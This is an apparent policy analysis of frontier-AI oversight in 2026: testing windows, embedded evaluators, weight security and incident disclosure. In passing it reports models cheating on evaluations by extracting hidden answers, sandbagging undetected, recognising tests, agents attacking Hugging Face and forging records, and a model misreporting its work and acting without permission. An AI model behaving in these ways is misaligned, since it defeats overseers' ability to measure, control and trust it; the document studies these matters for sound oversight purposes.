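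The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls the same period "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

Only GPT-5 comes close to the norm of 20 working days. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before OpenAI released it on 7 August. METR did its work in about 15 of those days and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI three working days to act on them before launch day. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the norm.

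The comparison is a little unfair to the companies because their own testers may have had a model for much longer than outsiders did, and the 20 days in AEF-1 do not apply to every minor update. But to check a company's own results, outsiders need time to do more than repeat a few of them.

### What uses up the days

Evaluators first have to connect the model to their own tasks and tools. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its harness, the software that lets a model run programs and work through multi-step tasks. Evaluators then have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that fails to break into a test network with one set of tools may succeed with another, so a low score means little until evaluators have tried several.

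The main test runs are slow because they use long tasks. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of work for a skilled person, for a model to complete it half of the time. It estimated about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure. An agent can take a long time on each attempt at such a task, and testers have to repeat the task because the same model may fail once and succeed the next time.

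Testers also have to check the results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as successes, its estimate rose from 11 hours to more than 270. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust and relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores to judge the model.

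The model may change during testing. SecureBio received two checkpoints, or saved versions, of GPT-5.5 during its eight days. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. If the company fixes a flaw, testers have to retry the attack and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. The company may then want to review the testers' report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

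Much of the work of testing a model before release takes the same time however long the testing window is. Suppose that setup takes one day, elicitation one and a half, adapting to a new checkpoint one, and analysis and writing one. That leaves a day and a half for the main runs in a window of six working days, and fifteen and a half in a window of 20. The longer window is about three times as long but leaves about ten times as much time for the main runs.

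### How many faults a longer test would find

Extra runs matter most for rare faults. In an invented example, testers can run ten copies of a model at once and each run takes an hour, so they complete 240 runs a day. The model has a fault that appears on average once in 5,000 runs, such as an attempt to break out of its test system. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^n

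| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of seeing the fault | If no fault appears, testers can be 95% confident that it is rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 720 | 13% | 1 in 240 |
| 8 | 1,920 | 32% | 1 in 640 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 62% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 62 | 14,880 | 95% | 1 in 5,000 |

Testers will probably miss the fault if they have three days, and they still have a 38% chance of missing it if they have 20. If customers ran the model a million times a day, they would encounter the fault about 200 times on the first day.

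The cap on usage matters as much as the number of days. If the company let the testers complete 1,600 runs a day, they would have the same 62% chance after three days as after 20 at the lower rate. If each run took eight hours instead of one, they would complete only 30 a day and have an 11% chance after 20 days. A statement that an evaluator had "three weeks" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

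The example assumes that testers start their runs on the first day. If setup takes two days, the chance of finding the fault falls from 13% to 5% in the three-day window, but only from 62% to 58% in the 20-day one. The example also treats finding a fault as a matter of chance, whereas a skilled tester who notices something odd will follow it up and may find a rare fault in an afternoon. On the other hand, one-hour runs will never reveal a fault that appears only after a model has worked on one problem for a week, no matter how many testers do.

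In 2026, OpenAI staff who used a model trained for long tasks saw new types of failure that pre-release evaluations had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company suspended access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations.

The example also assumes that testers recognise the fault when they see it and that the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, but neither assumption is safe for current models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately do worse in an evaluation, when told to, without its monitors detecting it. That was an artificial test, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor. But if a model did hide an ability without being told to, 20 days of the same tests could produce the same misleading score as three days.

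### Whether release pressure is the cause

The argument about incentives predicts short testing windows. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) states that competitive pressure shortens the time for adversarial tests, but it does not measure the effect, and other causes could produce the same numbers.

Companies now release models often, and many releases are modest updates. An evaluator who tested the previous version already has the tasks, tools and scores to compare with, so a week may be enough. This explains some short testing periods better than others. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored at or near the top of all its knowledge tests and higher than every human expert, which suggests that the model deserved careful testing. A series of small updates can also add up to a large change that no evaluator has studied for 20 days. Competition is one reason companies release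 so often, so frequent releases are not an entirely separate explanation for short tests.

Automation lets testers do more each day. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past user conversations, with privacy protections, to a new model to estimate how it will behave after launch. OpenAI says that this improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to notice that they were being tested. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work. A company that can do this may reasonably need less time for testing than it did in 2023. External evaluators benefit much less if they have to share a capped connection, and they lack the company's past conversations.

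Evaluators' limited resources also affect how thorough tests are. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before testing began. But limited resources explain thin tests better than they explain short testing windows, since a small organisation with little money needs more days to finish its work.

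Models' awareness of tests has a similar effect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is finding it harder to measure the capabilities that speed up AI research. If another week of tests would not settle the question, a company gains less by waiting, which could lead to shorter testing periods even without commercial pressure.

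The testing-time formula does not account for a company's ability to lengthen the testing window without delaying its launch, by giving evaluators access earlier. OpenAI did so with GPT-5. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a week before launch, which Anthropic itself described as "fairly short notice". Earlier access has drawbacks, since evaluators see an unfinished model, secrets may leak, and company staff have to help the evaluators, but these are much smaller than a month of lost sales. A short window may therefore mean that the company gave outside tests a low priority, rather than that it could not afford to delay the launch.

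Internal records could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Release pressure | Managers set the date before the tests and kept it when testers asked for more time, or windows shrank after a rival's launch |
| Small updates | Windows were short only for models similar to their predecessors |
| Automation | Evaluators completed as many useful tests as before in fewer days |
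| Evaluators' limits | Evaluators left days or runs unused, or declined earlier access |
| Awareness of tests | Extra days stopped changing the results, but later use revealed faults |
| Low priority for outsiders | Company staff used the model for weeks before evaluators received it |

GPT-4o fits the first row well, because OpenAI's leaders had set the release date before the tests began. No public records show whether this also happened for the launches in the table of testing times. Release pressure is a plausible cause of the shortest testing periods, and the industry's own statements about racing make it more plausible, but the number of days alone is not enough to prove it.

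### Minimum testing periods

A law could require companies to give evaluators at least 20 working days for testing before a release. Its main advantage is that it would apply equally to rivals, so Companies A and B in the earlier game, for example, could no longer take customers from each other by launching early.

The cost of longer testing depends on when testing starts. For the hypothetical company that loses $50 million for each week of delay, extending a one-week test to four weeks would cost $150 million if it delayed the launch by three weeks. It would cost far less if the company gave evaluators access three weeks earlier.

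If the clock starts early, a company could hand over a rough version of the model, wait 20 days and then release something quite different. Lawmakers could prevent this by restarting the clock after every significant change, but a company that finds a flaw on day 18 would then have a reason to leave it alone, since repairing it would mean waiting another month. A better rule might allow safety repairs with a short retest and restart the clock only for changes that could make the model more capable.

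A company can also give evaluators more days without giving them much access. An evaluator with 20 days and a tight cap on usage may learn less than one with three days and no cap. A useful rule would have to specify the number of runs, the tools and the versions without safeguards that evaluators can use. It would also have to specify who can act on the results, because testing does not protect anyone if the company is free to ignore them.

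A minimum period before release also does not address harm that occurs before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident. The paper also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. An evaluator with access only to the finished model cannot check those procedures, however long the access lasts.

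### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working inside the company before a release is in sight. METR had taken a step in that direction earlier in the year with an assessment that was not tied to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it a month's access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents the companies used themselves.

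On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion in METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to mistake that evaluation for formal oversight.

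The first results came in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models.

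This work led to a finding that a week of outside tests could hardly have produced. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Publishing a disagreement with Anthropic on such a sensitive point is some evidence of METR's independence.

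METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published evidence alone therefore falls well short of supporting the conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern when developers are competing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not free to discuss.

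### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The agreements of November 2026 are narrower. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further terms from OpenAI and Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

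| Evaluator | Time and staff | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose this and its effect on the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
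| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI also agreed that METR would study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he considers all four organisations good choices.

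Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help evaluators "find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter a worried tester from pursuing one.

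OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says there are no standards yet, and adds that there is no settled way to fund the work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluations. That would ease the shortage of skilled evaluators, but it would also make a large part of the field depend on money from a company it evaluates.

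Some of OpenAI's terms limit its control over what outside testers report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Transluce also plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A record of refusals over several launches would help to show whether release dates, secrecy or something else limits outside tests.

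### What embedding leaves unsolved

Embedded evaluators waste much less of a short testing window. An evaluator who already works with a company's tools does not need two days of setup for each model, and can follow a model through training instead of starting a week before launch. Continuous access is also better suited to models that companies keep updating, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, as Brundage and colleagues argue.

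But the first agreements do not replace tests before release. OpenAI's four evaluators will concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Evaluators may still get only a few days to test for other risks, such as whether a customer could use the next model to break into a hospital's computers. Transluce's restriction on internal models creates another gap, since OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

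No embedded evaluator can postpone a launch under the terms described here. OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff members and decides on each request for further access. The pilot ends after six weeks, although the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in 2027. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

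In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing requirements. A legal right of access would let an evaluator criticise a three-day testing window without risking being excluded from testing the next model before release.

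## Protecting model weights and reporting breaches

Longer tests do not stop someone from stealing a model's weights and training away its refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are an attractive target because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

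### Who loses from a theft

The damage from stolen model weights depends on what the thief does with them. A rival that sells the copied model takes the owner's customers. A foreign intelligence service is more likely to use it secretly, to break into other countries' networks or speed up its own research. This gives the service a powerful capability, though the owner may not lose any subscribers.

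Suppose that better security would cost a company $2 billion and lower the chance of a theft from 10% to 2%.

| Thief | Company's loss | Everyone's loss, including the company's | Expected saving to the company | Expected saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that uses the model in secret | $5 billion | $100 billion | $0.4 billion | $8 billion |
| A rival that sells the model | $100 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |

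If the company fears only the spy, it will not pay for the security, although the public would want it to. If it fears the rival, it will pay even though the public gains less than $2 billion, because much of what the company would lose would go to the rival and its customers. Companies can therefore protect their weights too much or too little.

The company in this example would pay for the security if a theft cost it more than $25 billion. That is only 1.4% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, so a theft that worried investors could easily cost its shareholders more. The weights are also becoming more valuable to their owners. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI takes over AI research, a model's value will come less from selling it to customers and more from the work it does inside the company. A thief who copied such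 a model could use it to do the same research.

But companies replace their models within months, so the theft of last year's model costs its owner little. A hostile state could still use that model to attack hospitals and power grids.

The American government has made clear that it wants to protect the capabilities of American frontier models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were extracting these capabilities. The companies use distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Distillation doesn't require stolen weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent it.

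Ideas are hard to protect too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a thief can learn some technical secrets from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. On 2 December the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A company may earn little from knowing how to break a cipher, but a foreign intelligence agency would value that knowledge highly.

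### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should usually stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
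|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly limited access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
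| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

A company has to protect every route to its model weights, because strong software defences do not help if a thief can bribe an engineer or find a forgotten copy of the weights. The first billion dollars spent on SL4 may therefore buy little protection until the company closes the remaining gaps, which makes the spending hard to justify to a manager who wants quick results.

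RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for security levels SL1 and SL2, but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow work, so a company reluctant to adopt those measures can find a respectable expert who considers them unnecessary.

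RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The group plans for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its draft standard, the work of Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on measures that companies must begin years ahead:

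- AI chips have to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so AI companies have to ask for them early.
- Buildings have to meet rules based on those for American intelligence facilities, including shielding against leaked radio signals.
- Staff with the most sensitive access need deep background checks and continuous monitoring, and companies may need the government's help to vet them.

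The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. They know the practical problems well, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the standard requires. The group says it tries to be "sensitive to competitive pressures".

### Where the companies stand

In May 2025 the task force's co-leader estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart (2025), *Security*). On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (as retold in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If both assessments are right, the companies advanced at most about one level in 18 months, but the comparison is rough because Thiergart's estimate was informal.

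Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and outsiders could have missed some defences. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had itself said that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It called sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use chains of unknown flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the standard and that it was investing heavily to do so.

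Anthropic and its critics agree that a capable state could probably steal the company's weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match their warnings about risk. This gap looks more like an incentive conflict than a disagreement about the facts. However, part of it exists because some protections would require chips that nobody has designed yet.

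### What security costs in speed

Strong security slows research, for example by limiting how fast data can leave a data centre. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights over the network would take 231 days, whether for a thief or for a researcher sending them to another data centre. Under the draft SL5 standard, the researcher would have to carry them there on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may become impossible.

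The same limit would allow roughly 25,000 tokens of text out per second, enough for about 500 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. That may be enough for a research team, but not for a company with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, or both ineffective and crippling. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special buildings that could serve a model at SL5, but with limited connections and fixed software.

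Restricting access also slows people down. Some of RAND's experts wanted to let only a few dozen people near the weights, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. The draft SL5 standard would require any code that touches the weights to be tested and digitally signed first. If each approval took two hours, a researcher who tries five changes a day would wait ten hours. RAND thinks better software could prevent much of this delay by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

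Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing up information as intelligence agencies do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Government security clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

SL4 also requires changing who has the final say. RAND's measures include a security team that other departments cannot force to compromise on security, and a policy of putting leak prevention ahead of the company's other goals. A company preparing a launch would find these measures harder to accept than the price of new hardware.

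OpenAI accepted some of these drawbacks to protect GPT-6 Astra. It isolated its development systems more strictly, monitored all of the model's activity and encrypted the saved checkpoints, so a thief would also need the key. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls while it introduced them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

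Anthropic postponed training its next model partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build more capable models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

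These decisions count against the simplest version of the argument, that companies never give up speed for security. But OpenAI had just suffered an expensive breach, and strict isolation gives a company more for its money because it protects against the company's own models as well as spies. Neither company has said publicly how close the changes will bring it to SL4.

A government that wants its companies to stay ahead also has reasons to dislike slow research. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of China and strict security would shorten that lead by two months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, whether the security is worthwhile depends on how likely a theft is. Cutting the chance from 50% to 30% would raise the expected lead from 4.5 months to 4.9, but cutting it from 20% to 10% would lower the expected lead from 7.2 months to 6.3. The case for security is stronger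 if sabotage also counts. Thiergart argues that once AI does much of the research, a rival state might damage an American model even if it had an equally good one.

Holding every company to the same requirement would stop a careful company from losing ground to less careful domestic competitors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. Such rules also need inspectors, and another RAND report, which draws on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, lists compliance checks and enforcement among the essential parts of a working system.

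### Why a company may keep a breach secret

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

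OpenAI's executives may have been right about the hacker, but they made that judgement without the FBI or the intelligence agencies, which are far better able to find out whether someone works for a foreign state. Most data breach laws protect personal information, so a company that loses only research secrets often has no duty to tell anyone.

A company can have a financial reason to keep a breach secret even when reporting it would help many others. Imagine ten companies that use the same faulty software. One suffers a breach, and each of the other nine faces a 20% chance of an attack that would cost it $50 million. A warning would halve that chance, saving each of them $5 million on average, or $45 million in all. But giving the warning would cost the breached company $20 million in legal fees and lost customers, so it is better off saying nothing.

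If each of the ten companies suffered one such breach a year and always reported it, each would pay $20 million and receive warnings worth $45 million. All ten would therefore gain from a rule requiring everyone to report. A confidential report to a government body could lower the cost further, provided the government passed the warning on.

Some delays have better reasons, because announcing a flaw before anyone can repair it helps other attackers. OpenAI told JFrog privately about the flaw in its package store in early July 2026, which gave JFrog the chance to fix it. Companies also invite outsiders to look for flaws. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports that a participant in one such programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT.

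### How quickly companies disclosed the incidents of 2026

Companies told the public about the main incidents of 2026 much sooner than OpenAI did in 2023.

| Incident | When the company learned of it | When the public received an account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker reads OpenAI's internal messages | By April 2023 | July 2024, from The New York Times | At least 15 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Mid-July 2026 | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Days |
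| OpenAI's part in that attack | 20 July 2026 | Late July, from OpenAI | 11 days at most |
| Contractors use Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission | April 2026 | August, in Anthropic's risk report | About four months |

Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered its own part in it. Hugging Face was also investigating, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI's quick disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew.

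Anthropic had more choice about the contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people working for outside suppliers exploited a flaw to access models without permission. One was Mythos Preview, which was open to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip. Nobody took any weights or customer data.

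In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information "that it did not have to disclose", although he has to presume that it left out nothing worse. Frank reports are risky for a company because critics can quote its admissions about security against it, while a rival with the same weaknesses but a vaguer report attracts less attention.

Anthropic announced the first three break-ins by its own models days after OpenAI's disclosure (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*).

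### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

All three of these places have a law on reporting serious AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other two laws already apply.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
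| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under definitions close to California's | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred | The state |

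The European rules deal with stolen weights most directly. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. They also have to secure their models against insiders and criminals, a standard close to RAND's SL3. Each company decides whether a breach is "serious" and which other attackers to prepare for.

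California's SB 53 has a large gap in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it to read diplomats' email, the company might not have to report it. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company is the first to judge whether an event fits.

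Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it mainly if the agents' forged records counted as deception of that kind. The 2023 breach probably wouldn't have required a report either, because the hacker took no weights and nobody was injured.

Fines add little pressure to report a breach. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while the company in the earlier example would lose $20 million by reporting. Fear that a hidden breach will come out later is a stronger reason to report, but only if someone outside the company is likely to find out. California also exempts the reports from public records requests. This makes it easier for companies to be frank, but other companies learn about a danger only if officials warn them.

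The deadlines also depend on what a company notices and how it interprets the evidence. If the European code's five-day limit applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's five days would have started on 20 July, when it connected the attack to its agents. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in May.

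## Delayed releases and promises to wait

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models that they could have sold, trained or used sooner. These delays are the main evidence against the argument that commercial pressure makes companies neglect security. They don't refute it outright, because it is consistent with companies waiting, but for less time than the public would want. The strength of this evidence depends on what each company gave up and what else could explain its decision.

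### The delays of 2026

| Dates in 2026 | What the company held back | Main reason | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic: general access to Claude Mythos | The model's skill at cyberattacks | About two months | A safer version in June |
| July and August | OpenAI: training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
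| Summer | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Two incidents with its own models | Several weeks | Training resumed under tighter controls |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and its release | Possible "critical" cyber capabilities | "A certain number of weeks" | Release in stages |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions | Permanent | A successor in November |
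| November to January | Anthropic: start of training for its next model | Protection of the weights, alignment | At least six weeks | Still under way in early December |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak filters against misuse | Until the filters improve | Some launches postponed |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | More tests, stronger monitoring | Not stated | Limited use in the meantime |

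The summer pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI followed accidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the incidents that led to Anthropic's pause happened in a UK AISI cybersecurity test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. Further tests confirmed that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations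 and then to paying customers. The company had not published an earlier launch date, so the actual delay may have been longer or shorter than the 27 days between the August announcement and the release.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Zeff reported, but the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

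Accounts differ on what Anthropic's latest six-week delay covers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to a model's public release. But in the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage of training. Rojas also distinguishes the pretraining pause from the paused releases and the limits on internal use, for which Amodei gave no length. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, including two released on 9 November.

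### What makes a delay a costly signal

A costly signal is an action that reveals what kind of company took it, because a different kind would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose that a four-week delay costs $200 million in profit, and that looking careful earns a company $100 million in extra sales and goodwill. A company that cares only about profit would launch on time. A company that would also pay $150 million to spare outsiders an attack that the delay would prevent would wait, because the delay is worth $250 million to it. Observers could therefore tell the two companies apart by whether they waited.

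If looking careful earned $300 million instead, both companies would wait, and nobody could infer their motives from the delay. The same would be true if a company had too few chips to serve new customers, because it would lose very little by waiting. The public would still be safer in either case, but it could not count on a company to wait again when the rewards changed.

### Mythos and Astra

When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, it gave up about two months of general sales of its most capable model for cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, so customers who could not get Mythos had an alternative, though it is unclear how many chose it. The people most at risk from Mythos were potential hacking victims rather than Anthropic's customers, so the restriction is better evidence of concern for outsiders than a delay to fix a faulty product would be.

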